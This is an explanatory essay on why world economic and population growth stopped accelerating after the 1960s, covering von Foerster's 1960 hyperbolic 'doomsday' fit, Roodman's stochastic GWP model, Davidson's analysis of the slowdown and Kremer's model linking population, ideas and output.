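# Why world economic growth stopped accelerating: the post-1960s slowdown and the hyperbolic trend

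## Hyperbolic growth and the 1960 prediction of infinite population

World economic growth is the annual rise in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Over most of recorded history, growth was very slow and came mainly from rising population, but it sped up over time. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, put GWP in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 prices, twice its level in 2000, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. In the decades after 1960, population growth began to slow, and GWP kept growing but its growth stopped accelerating. Economists still disagree about why.

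### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same. Savings at 2% interest double about every 35 years, whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a million. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the size of whatever is growing, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. "Acceleration" here means a rise in the percentage rate, so an economy that grows 3% every year isn't accelerating, even though it adds more dollars each year than it did the year before.

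Two towns each start with 1,000 people. The first doubles every 100 years, so it has 2,000 people after 100 years and 4,000 after 200. The second also takes 100 years to double the first time, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next takes 50 years and the one after that takes 25. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 200, so by year 200 the second town has doubled infinitely many times.

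A single equation covers both towns:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Y is the quantity that grows, dY/dt is the amount it gains per year, s is a constant that sets the general pace, and B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, sY^B. If B is zero, that rate is just s, whatever the size, and growth is exponential. If B is negative, growth slows as Y gets bigger. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic and the solution is

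Y(t) = [sB(t* − t)]^(−1/B), with t* = t₀ + 1/(sB·Y₀^B)

where Y₀ is the size at the starting date t₀. The important part is t*, a fixed date in the future. As t gets closer to t*, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and because the exponent is negative Y grows without limit. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The growth rate at any moment works out as 1/[B(t* − t)], so it depends only on B and the time left. With B equal to 1, growth is 2% a year fifty years before the end date, 4% a year at twenty-five years, and 100% a year with one year to go. A smaller B pushes the date back, but any B above zero gives a finite one.

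### What von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did

In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (*Science*, 1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot claimed that the human population had been growing hyperbolically for two thousand years. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot worked with him at the University of Illinois.

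Von Foerster and colleagues started by disagreeing with biologists' usual assumption that crowding slows population growth. Under that assumption, animals filling a space compete for food, the growth rate falls, and the population levels off along an S-shaped curve, roughly as fruit flies do in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that can't communicate well, but not for people, who can communicate and so form coalitions. They suggested treating humanity almost as a single player in a game against nature, in which a larger coalition might play better. They wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the number of people, which is the equation above with B equal to 1/k.

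To test it they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and dropped any that looked like copies of one another. They then fitted the constants by least squares, the method that makes the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result, with t as the calendar year, was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 means B is almost exactly 1, so each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. (The article prints 0.445 for this fraction, but its general formula gives 0.50.) The typical gap between curve and data was about 7%, which is small for figures that reach back to antiquity. The authors also calculated that Charlemagne could have estimated the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own lifetimes.

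The exact day, November 13, was a joke based on von Foerster's birthday, which the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted date of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error was five and a half years either way. It is harder to tell how much else was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has been through von Foerster's papers, points out in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, answering hostile letters to *Science* with straight-faced defences of the mathematics. An early draft had humanity "choke" to death, while the published version says our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death".

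Von Foerster and colleagues seriously proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls von Foerster telling him that he meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha wrote this decades after the conversation, but the last page of the 1960 article supports his account.

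### The formula against the count

The date has now passed, and anyone can check the formula with a calculator. For 1960, the time left is 2026.87 − 1960 = 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The table repeats the calculation for later years, with rounded counts, and adds the growth rate at each point on the curve, which is 0.99 divided by the years left.

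| Year | Formula | Counted population | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | a little over 5 billion | 2.7% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | 14% a year |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion | over 100% a year |

Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, published a similar comparison on the day itself and called the first three decades "an impressive track record". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), which summarises an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, reports that the hyperbola was consistently more accurate than conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published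 a follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population had by then passed 5 billion, while the formula gives 4.7 billion for that year. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

That late date is a bit misleading, though, because it comes from comparing totals. The break appears much sooner in growth rates. Roodman puts the peak of world population growth at 2.1% a year, in 1968, when the rate on the curve was only 1.7%, so population was building up a lead over the curve. The curve's rate then kept rising, passing 2.1% around 1980 and reaching 2.7% by 1990, while actual growth fell and has since halved. The two rates must therefore have crossed before 1980, but the lead from the 1960s hid the change in the totals for more than a decade.

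Cohen's explanation to Gibbs was that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, which has no term for choice, but a little unfair to the article, whose last section is about that possibility. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. So the cut that von Foerster and colleagues called for did happen, without a world authority running a peoplo-stat. Pielke credits families who chose to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling spread and people moved to cities.

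### Infinity before Christmas

An obvious objection is that nobody should have taken the curve seriously, since a population can't be infinite. The economist Robert Solow, whose model of growth is the textbook standard, made the best-known version of this complaint. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), he remarked that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually pass any bound, as exponential growth does, and quite another to say it will do so "before Christmas".

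Solow was writing about theories of capital (machines, buildings and, in some versions, skills and knowledge), but his mathematics is the same. He assumed that an economy invests a fraction s of its output and that output equals K^(1+h), where K is the stock of capital. Capital then grows by sK^(1+h) a year, which is the equation above with K in place of Y and h in place of B. He then set h at 0.05, so that 20% more capital yields a bit more than 21% more output, a feedback so slight that economists might never detect it in data. Even so, if a country invests a tenth of its output and its capital is worth about one year's output, its output becomes infinite in roughly 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years. Solow was answering the defence that the explosion might be a million years away and therefore harmless. Delaying it that long would require an h too small to distinguish from zero.

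I think the argument succeeds against the claim that the equation is a law that holds at every scale, but it is much weaker against the claim that the equation describes a certain stretch of the past.

Roodman replies that an infinity in a model is a sign that the model becomes inaccurate outside some range of conditions, where a factor that was safe to ignore starts to matter. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate enough for cricket balls but wrong near the speed of light. Roodman also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret a singularity as a sign of a coming "change of regime", like the point at which water boils.

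For population, the equation leaves out the nine months children take to arrive and the many years they take to grow up. A national birth rate above 6% of the population a year is practically unknown, and the curve required faster growth than that from about 2010, so it was bound to fail by then even if nobody died. It actually failed decades earlier, with growth at around 2%, so biology wasn't the limit that ended it. For output, Roodman points to the time it takes to adopt inventions. His equations treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, but any lag turns the infinity into a very large number.

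The formula also breaks down when run backwards. Von Foerster and colleagues found that it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Nobody takes this as a reason to reject the fit for the years 1 to 1958, but researchers dispute how far beyond those years the formula holds. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found slow exponential growth at first, with hyperbolic growth starting only around 1700.

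Under this defence, the equation holds only within bounds set by things outside it, so no one can tell from a good fit to the past when the fit will end. Birchenall's essay gives the example of an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, and would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The hyperbola is a decent summary of what happened over a long period, but to learn why the trend stopped or whether it will resume, one has to know what was producing it.

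### From people to output

Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so gross world product (GWP) could grow little faster than population. Roodman fitted a similar curve to GWP, and it reaches infinity in 2047. But output and population need not grow together, since a world with fewer births can still produce more per person.

An economy's output depends largely on technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity (TFP), the output from each combined unit of labour and capital. New technology matters most at the frontier, the country or countries with the highest technology and income per person, usually represented by the United States. Poorer countries can grow quickly for a while by adopting existing technology, but frontier countries have to invent new technology. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that income per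 person at the frontier has grown by about 2.0% a year since the 1880s, which is exponential growth, with no sign of a hyperbolic trend.

The fall in births is part of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall and then birth rates do, leaving richer societies with fewer children. This explains why population stopped following the hyperbolic curve, but it is less clear whether it also explains the slowdown in output. If new technology depends on how many people there are to invent it, fewer births could have slowed the growth of both population and output. Ideas might also have become harder to find, or the smooth curve might have been an illusion. Whether the cause of the slowdown could be reversed is an open question.

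## When growth left the trend, and by how much

Discussions of the slowdown often treat three changes as one. World population growth and GWP growth both peaked in the 1960s, but income per person at the frontier had stopped accelerating by about 1900. A cause whose timing fits one of these changes may therefore be decades too early or too late for another.

### Population, world output and frontier income

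Population is the easiest of these to measure. FRED's *Population Growth for World*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, peaks at 2.12% in 1963. This doesn't seriously conflict with Roodman's date of 1968, because growth stayed between 2.0% and 2.1% in every year from 1963 to 1972. It fell to about 1.75% by the late 1970s and hardly changed over the next decade. Most of the decline came after 1990. Growth was down to 1.36% in 2000 and reached a low of 0.83% in 2021, during the pandemic, before recovering slightly to 0.96% by 2024. The United Nations (2024) puts world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

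The most useful source for output is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay. It lists estimates of GWP, world population and French income per person, based largely on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. By these estimates, GWP grew 0.8% a year from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913, and 1.8% from 1913 to 1950, a period with two world wars and a depression. The table gives yearly growth rates for each decade since 1950, calculated from the same figures.

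| Period | GWP | World population | GWP per person | French income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

GWP growth fell by about two percentage points between the 1960s and the 1980s, almost entirely because output per person grew more slowly. Population growth fell by only about a quarter of a point. After 2000, output per person grew nearly as fast as it had in the 1950s, but slower population growth kept GWP growth below 4%.

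This makes it hard to attribute the drop after 1970 directly to the fall in world births. World population growth had barely slowed by then, and fewer births in 1970 wouldn't have reduced the number of workers or researchers until about 1990. The timing fits better with the fall in productivity growth that began around 1973. If fewer births contributed to the earlier slowdown, it must have been through the rich countries, where families started getting smaller in the 19th century.

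Those are also the countries where income per person has grown most steadily. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts growth in US income per person at 1.8% a year since 1870, enough to multiply it about 14 times. Tom Davidson wrote the report at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker where Roodman also worked. In long series for the United States, England and France, he found clear acceleration in data starting in 1700, some in data starting in 1800, and very little in data starting around 1900. He judged this by eye, and notes that the steady trend is less striking outside the United States.

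Even the steady US growth rate may overstate underlying growth. Davidson cites an estimate by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that 20–40% of the growth in US output per person over about sixty years came from a better allocation of talent, as women and people of colour entered professions that had been largely closed to them. An economy can make that gain only once. Frontier countries have also spent a rising share of their income on research, which should have sped up growth. Without these changes, growth at the frontier might well have slowed.

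### How catch-up growth hides the frontier

Even if income at the frontier stopped accelerating around 1900, catch-up growth in poorer countries that were adopting existing technology kept GWP growth rising until the 1960s.

World growth is an average of national growth rates, weighted by the size of each economy. Suppose frontier countries produce half of the world's output and grow by 2% a year, while the other half grows by 5%. The world then grows by 3.5%. The faster-growing countries' share of output rises, and when it reaches 60%, world growth is 3.8%. World growth has accelerated even though no country is growing any faster. This can't go on forever, because a country that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Roodman gives Japan as an example of rapid growth that turned out to be temporary. When every country has caught up, world growth in this example falls back to 2%.

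The table above shows a similar pattern from 2000 to 2010, when French income per person grew by only 0.6% a year while the world average grew by 2.6%, mostly because of countries such as China. Anyone looking only at the world total would have seen a recovery. France is an imperfect stand-in for the frontier, though, because its growth of 4% a year in the 1950s and 1960s was partly catch-up with the United States.

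So GWP is a poor guide to when the frontier changed, but it is still the series that best fits a hyperbola and the one whose deviation Roodman measured most carefully.

### Roodman's simulated histories

Von Foerster's curve is completely smooth, so it can't tell anyone how large a gap between curve and data ought to be a surprise. History has plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and even if the hyperbolic tendency were real, actual output would wander around it. Roodman therefore built a stochastic model, meaning one with randomness in it. In simplified form, his equation for the percentage growth rate is

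growth rate = sY^B + δ + ε

The first term is the one from the hyperbolic equation, with Y now standing for GWP. The constant δ accounts for wear and loss, and its fitted value is close to zero. The last term, ε, is a random shock at every instant. Shocks have lasting effects because a plague that shrinks the economy also shrinks sY^B, so growth is slower from then on. Roodman gives the example of an epidemic or a change in climate that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

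The quantity 1/Y^B, where Y is GWP, gets smaller as GWP grows. Along a smooth hyperbola, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when GWP becomes infinite. In Roodman's model, it follows a random path downwards instead, and GWP becomes infinite when that path reaches zero. Each run of the model gives a different date, so the forecast is a spread of dates.

Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They start with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a GWP of $1.6 billion. He used one figure per decade after 1950, because short-run slumps and recoveries in annual figures could hide a long-run tendency to accelerate. That left 35 data points. He gave the oldest, which are very uncertain, about a third of the weight of modern ones.

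The fitted value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time GWP becomes about 3.5 times larger. Roodman then ran the model 10,000 times, starting in 10,000 BCE. The runs vary enormously. In a smaller batch of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still hadn't by the year 5000. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, so it looks like a fairly typical run.

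When the simulations start from 2019 instead, the median year in which GWP becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that this explosion never happens is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make it merely possible.

The 16-year range is too narrow because it leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong. It also depends on one choice of data. With annual figures after 1950, the median moves to 2073, and with data going back a million years (and one figure per decade after 1950), it moves to 2041. More worryingly, the median date for the explosion has been receding. It was 2031 when Roodman ended the data in 2000 as a check, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later.

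### Ranking real history among the simulations

To find out when actual growth departed from the model, Roodman measured how surprising each GWP figure was. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of paths forward from the previous observation, and ranked actual GWP among the results. For 1820, for example, he used the data up to 1700 and ran the model forward 120 years. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, ranked at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. If the model were right, the ranks for different dates would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high rank at one date would not help predict the rank at the next.

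The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's data by then included the early industrial revolution. Davidson reads the rank for 1980 as between the 40th and 50th percentiles, which is unremarkable. The ranks for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 are between the 20th and 30th percentiles.

None of the recent ranks is surprising on its own, since a result at the 25th percentile or lower turns up a quarter of the time. Four in a row below the 30th percentile is more surprising, since four independent draws would all fall that low less than 1% of the time. But nobody picked that cut-off in advance, and it is easy to find patterns in a short series after the fact.

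Roodman also tested the ranks from a single fit to the whole series. They passed a test for being evenly spread, though he warns that they may have passed only because there are so few of them. They failed a test for independence (p = 0.007, meaning a pattern this strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time). In this fit, the ranks have fallen with every observation since 1960.

That failure is hard to interpret because, in the model, growth in the 2010s depends on the size of the economy in 2010 and not on how fast it grew in the 2000s. Real economies have good and bad spells that last for decades. Davidson points out that allowing for these spells would make the recent figures less surprising. It would also make the industrial revolution less surprising and widen the range around 2047. Treating the slowdown as a long bad spell therefore means giving up much of the model's precision.

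Roodman repeated the exercise for French income per person, his proxy for the frontier. He chose France because it was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has unusually good records, including wages for work on Chartres Cathedral. Davidson reports that every observation after 1870 was below the model's median, most of them between the 20th and 35th percentiles, so the shortfall lasted much longer than the one in GWP.

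This result deserves less weight than the GWP test. The French series has only 21 data points, and the fitted model is so unstable that its median run from 10,000 BCE explodes before 6000 BCE. It's also odd that French growth in the 1950s and 1960s falls below the model's predictions, since it was the fastest in the series. The raw American record is better evidence that growth at the frontier stopped accelerating.

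### Earlier slowdowns

Growth has slowed or stalled before and then picked up again. GWP grew more slowly from 200 BCE to 1000 CE than in the previous thousand years, and didn't grow at all between 1200 and 1400, a period that includes the Black Death. If the recent slowdown resembles those, the old trend might resume.

Davidson compared the ancient and recent slowdowns by how long they lasted and by how much the world economy grew during them. The recent one has lasted about 50 years, against 1,200 for the ancient one. But the world economy grew by a factor of 5.4 between 1970 and 2020, compared with only 1.7 between 200 BCE and 1000 CE. He thinks both measures matter. Calendar time is relevant if shocks such as pandemics and bad rulers are the cause, because they last for roughly fixed lengths of time.

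The hyperbolic model ties the growth rate to the size of the economy. With B at 0.55, a 1.7-fold expansion should raise the growth rate by about a third. If growth failed to rise by that much, the cause could easily be bad luck or an error in the ancient data. A 5.4-fold expansion should make growth about two and a half times faster. Instead, GWP growth fell from around 5% in the 1960s to around 3.5% in the 2010s. Davidson cautiously concludes that the recent slowdown probably has some systematic cause.

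He then argues that the deviation at the frontier is two to three times larger, because it has lasted about 120 years instead of 50 and frontier economies grew 10 to 15 times larger instead of 5.4 times. The comparison of durations is sound. The comparison of sizes overstates the difference a bit, partly because it mixes total output in England with income per person in the United States. It also compares multiples, while the model works in doublings. A 5.4-fold rise is about 2.4 doublings and a 10- to 15-fold rise is 3.3 to 3.9, so the frontier deviation is about one and a half times as large when measured in doublings.

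A defender of the hyperbolic trend can reply that Roodman's model describes the world as a whole, not any one part of it. Perhaps the frontier advances in spurts, when one discovery opens the way to many others, and catch-up growth keeps the world on trend between them. Davidson accepts that this is possible but objects that catch-up would have to speed up whenever the frontier slowed down, over many centuries, and nobody has suggested why it should. Catch-up also can't make up for a slow frontier for long, because world output can't keep accelerating unless the frontier eventually accelerates too.

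### The growth the model expected in 2020

Another way to measure the deviation is to ask how fast the model thinks the world should be growing now. The fitted value of s is 0.000147 when GWP is in billions of dollars, and GWP in 2019 was 73,640 billion. That gives

0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 0.071

or about 7% a year. Davidson likewise reports a median prediction of 7% for 2020, made before anyone could take the pandemic into account. Actual growth had been running at 3% to 4%.

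The same calculation for earlier years helps to date the departure. In 1960, during the post-war boom, the world economy was growing at around 5%, about twice the curve's rate of 2.2%. By 1980 the curve's rate had reached 3.5%, while actual growth over the next decade was 3.1%, so the two rates crossed around 1980, at about the same time as they did for population. The gap then widened, with the curve's rate at 4.9% in 2000 and 6.0% in 2010. These figures come from a fit that already includes the slow decades. Some of the shortfall in the 1980s may just have offset the boom's above-trend growth, but that explanation gets weaker with each decade because the gap has kept growing.

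This error arises because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy without using its recent growth rate. Davidson built an alternative in which growth in each period is correlated with growth in the period before, so its forecasts start from the actual rate of about 3%. He calls it less theoretically principled than Roodman's model. He used both to forecast the first year of explosive growth, which he defines as GWP growth above 30% a year.

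| Model | Median year of explosive growth | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's | 2043 | 2034 to 2065 |
| Davidson's, starting from actual growth | 2082 | 2035 to 2870 |

The starting growth rate matters because, on a smooth hyperbola, it determines how long it takes for output to become infinite. With B at 0.55, that takes about 26 years from 7% growth and about 60 years from 3%. The economy growing at 3% takes longer because its growth rate must still go through slow doublings that have already happened in Roodman's model.

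The early end of the range barely moves, but the late end shifts by eight centuries. Davidson's version still allows for a quick return to acceleration, but with much less confidence. When he also gave old data less weight, because the world may work differently now, the median moved to about 2090. Separately, he refitted Roodman's model to shorter stretches of history. The model still gave better-than-even odds of explosive growth by 2100 when the data started in 1300 or earlier, but not when the data started in 1600.

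All of these forecasts extrapolate from past growth alone, without modeling births, research or machines. Neither 2047 nor 2082 is therefore a prediction about any particular technology.

### Noise or a structural break

A structural break is a lasting change in how an economy works, rather than a run of bad luck within the same system. The case for a break in population growth is very strong, because the growth rate has fallen while the number of people has more than doubled. On a hyperbolic trend, the growth rate would have risen as the population grew.

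The evidence from GWP since 1970 is less clear. Davidson considers the recent figures only a moderate reason to distrust Roodman's model, and that seems fair judging by the ranks alone. The model made a larger error in the other direction in the 19th century, and random shocks can produce a run of mildly disappointing decades. But the balance of evidence favors a real departure from the trend, because the gap has kept widening even though the fastest catch-up growth in history has raised world output.

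The evidence from the frontier is harder to attribute to chance. If the hyperbolic trend had held, the growth rate of income per person would have risen several times over in 120 years, as income and research spending increased enormously, but it has hardly risen at all. Roodman allows that steady growth may be a deviation lasting a century or so, and Davidson, who puts more weight on a break, still thinks 120 years is too short a record to rule out another acceleration. But the break seems real, and its date matters for any explanation because growth stopped accelerating in the richest countries around 1900, six decades before world population growth peaked.

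## How output, population and ideas fed one another

A leading explanation of the long acceleration before 1900 is a feedback loop between ideas, output and population. When someone invents a better plough, a village grows more food, more of its children survive, and the village gets bigger. It then has more people who might invent something, so the next improvement comes sooner and growth speeds up.

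Few dispute that ideas raise output. The claim that extra output leads to a larger population comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until it runs short of food. His claim fits the long period before 1800 quite well, but it doesn't fit rich countries now. The claim that more people produce more ideas is the hardest of the three to test.

Economists call an input to production accumulable if its stock grows when output grows. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in new machines and buildings. If Malthus was right that population rose with output, labour used to be accumulable too, and so was technology, because there were more people to invent things. Land was the main input that did not grow with output.

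### Why everyone can use the same idea

If one farmer is using a plough, nobody else can use it, but any number of farmers can copy its design. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson, who had long before compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another without dimming the first.

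Non-rivalry leads to increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Davidson asks readers to imagine an exact copy of every factory and every worker in it. The new factories use the same designs as the old ones and make as much, so output doubles without anyone having to reinvent anything. If technology also doubles, each factory makes twice as much, and output quadruples.

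In Roodman's worked example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input gains four units, going from 2 to 6. Every input has tripled, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, from 4 to 36.

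The table adds one more generation, and a column for an economy whose technology never improves.

| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

If technology stays at 1, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. If technology grows too, output first quadruples, then grows ninefold, then 49-fold.

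Roodman also ran a much finer computer simulation, with 100 million steps of ten minutes each. The simulation starts with many people, primitive technology and little capital. Population falls at first, and after about 500 years the economy is almost at a standstill. Then it begins to grow noticeably, and within a few centuries it reaches infinity. A long period of apparent stagnation is therefore consistent with the loop, which can run for centuries before its effect is noticeable.

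### Kremer's model with fixed land

Roodman's worked example leaves out land, which a farming economy can't copy. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, included it and showed that growth can still accelerate. In his simplest version, output is

Y = A·p^(1−m)

where A is technology, p is the number of people and m is land's share of output. A stands for TFP, so a 10% rise in A means 10% more output from the same people and land. The amount of land never changes, so Kremer sets it to 1. He suggests one third as a generous figure for m, because landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half of the crop and even very poor economies do some work besides farming. With m at one third, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, and income per person drops by about a fifth.

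Income per person is Y/p, or A/p^m. Kremer assumes that population rises whenever income is above a subsistence level, ȳ, and falls whenever it is below. If population adjusts instantly, income always equals ȳ, and rearranging A/p^m = ȳ gives the number of people that technology can support:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/m)

If m is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/m times as fast as technology.

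Kremer then gives everyone the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use each invention, technology grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/m times as fast as that, so

growth rate of population = (g/m) × p

Doubling the population doubles the growth rate. This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1, as in von Foerster's fit. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted their curve without an economic model, but Kremer derived the same shape from assumptions about farming, births and invention.

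Population can't adjust instantly, so a fuller version of the model makes its growth rate depend on income. Faster population growth then requires higher income, so income must gradually rise further above subsistence as the loop speeds up. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow, and income rises rapidly. Kremer also assumes that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, which eventually slows population growth.

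### The condition for acceleration

The simple model makes two strong assumptions about discovery: that ten times as many people make ten times as much progress, and that progress gets no harder as technology improves. Kremer relaxes both with a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·p^λ·A^φ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra people working at the same time raise the rate of discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work, and higher if they learn from one another, as they may in cities. φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further progress. In the simple model, φ is 1. If φ is 0, each person adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage as technology improves. If φ is negative, the amount itself also shrinks as technology improves.

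Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g·p^λ/A^(1−φ). More people raise this rate, but if φ is below 1, better technology lowers it. With income at subsistence, A equals ȳ·p^m. Substituting that, and remembering that population grows 1/m times as fast as technology, gives

growth rate of population = c × p^(λ − m(1−φ))

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. For φ below 1, that means

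λ/(1−φ) > m

If population rises by 1% on the same land, technology must improve by m% to keep income from falling. The extra people speed up discovery, and technology can improve by λ/(1−φ)% before its growth rate drops back to where it was. If this is more than m%, growth accelerates.

The condition is easy to meet when land is the only fixed input. With λ at 1 and φ at 0, the left side is 1, three times Kremer's generous figure for land's share. Population growth is then proportional to p^(2/3), so it still accelerates, though less sharply than in the simple model. If the model includes capital, land's share might be only a tenth, which would raise the exponent to 0.9. Kremer also estimated λ and φ by fitting the equation to both the long-run population record and modern growth, which he put at 2% a year for TFP and 1% for population. This gives λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, so the left side is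 2.

Davidson's appendix derives the same condition from Kremer's equations, although the last line of the derivation rewrites it incorrectly. The appendix also covers a simplified version of Roodman's model, in which capital, labour and technology all grow through investment. The condition in that model is α + β > −φ/(1−φ), where α and β are the shares of capital and labour. Land's share m is the remainder, so α + β = 1 − m and the condition simplifies to 1/(1−φ) > m, which is the earlier condition with λ = 1.

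The conditions match because research effort rises in proportion to output in both models. In Kremer's model, people do the research, and when income per person is fixed, doubling output doubles the population. In Roodman's version, society spends part of its output on research. The result depends on extra output leading to extra research, and on measuring technology as TFP. If output rose with A^σ instead of A, the left side would be λσ/(1−φ).

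Davidson also tries φ = −2.1, a cautious estimate based on modern research. With λ = 1, the left side falls to 0.32, which is slightly too low if land's share is one third but more than enough if it is a tenth. So even if ideas had been that hard to find throughout history, growth would probably have accelerated for as long as more output meant more people.

### Other ways to explain the same curve

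Kremer built on a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee. Lee used the economist Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow the old ones. Kremer objects that necessity is a poor explanation of the long run, because it implies that people would have invented less as they got richer, but income and the pace of invention rose together.

Lee's equations also differ mathematically from Kremer's. As Davidson sets them out, the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of population, so each doubling of population raises that rate by the same amount. Growth still accelerates without limit, but more gently than in Kremer's model. The equations are linear in logarithms, so the growth rate rises exponentially. Growth is therefore never strictly hyperbolic, and population does not reach infinity on a fixed date.

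Another possibility is that technology speeds up by itself and population merely follows. In Kremer's general equation, this means setting λ to 0, which requires a φ of about 4 to match the history of population. Technology's growth rate would then rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Kremer points out that technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate had not risen by anything like that much. A recent fall in φ from 4 could explain this, but it is hard to see why existing knowledge should have become so much less useful just as systematic science replaced tinkering.

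### A million years of population growth

To test the model, Kremer took estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of that period. In the best fit, annual growth in per cent equals 0.52 times the population in billions, plus a constant close to zero, which accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the exponent on population instead of assuming it was 1, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

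The table compares the rule with Kremer's data for some of the periods.

| Period | Population at start | Growth by the rule | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 million | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 million | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| 1–200 CE | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1930–1940 | 2.0 billion | 1.04% | 1.08% |
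| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

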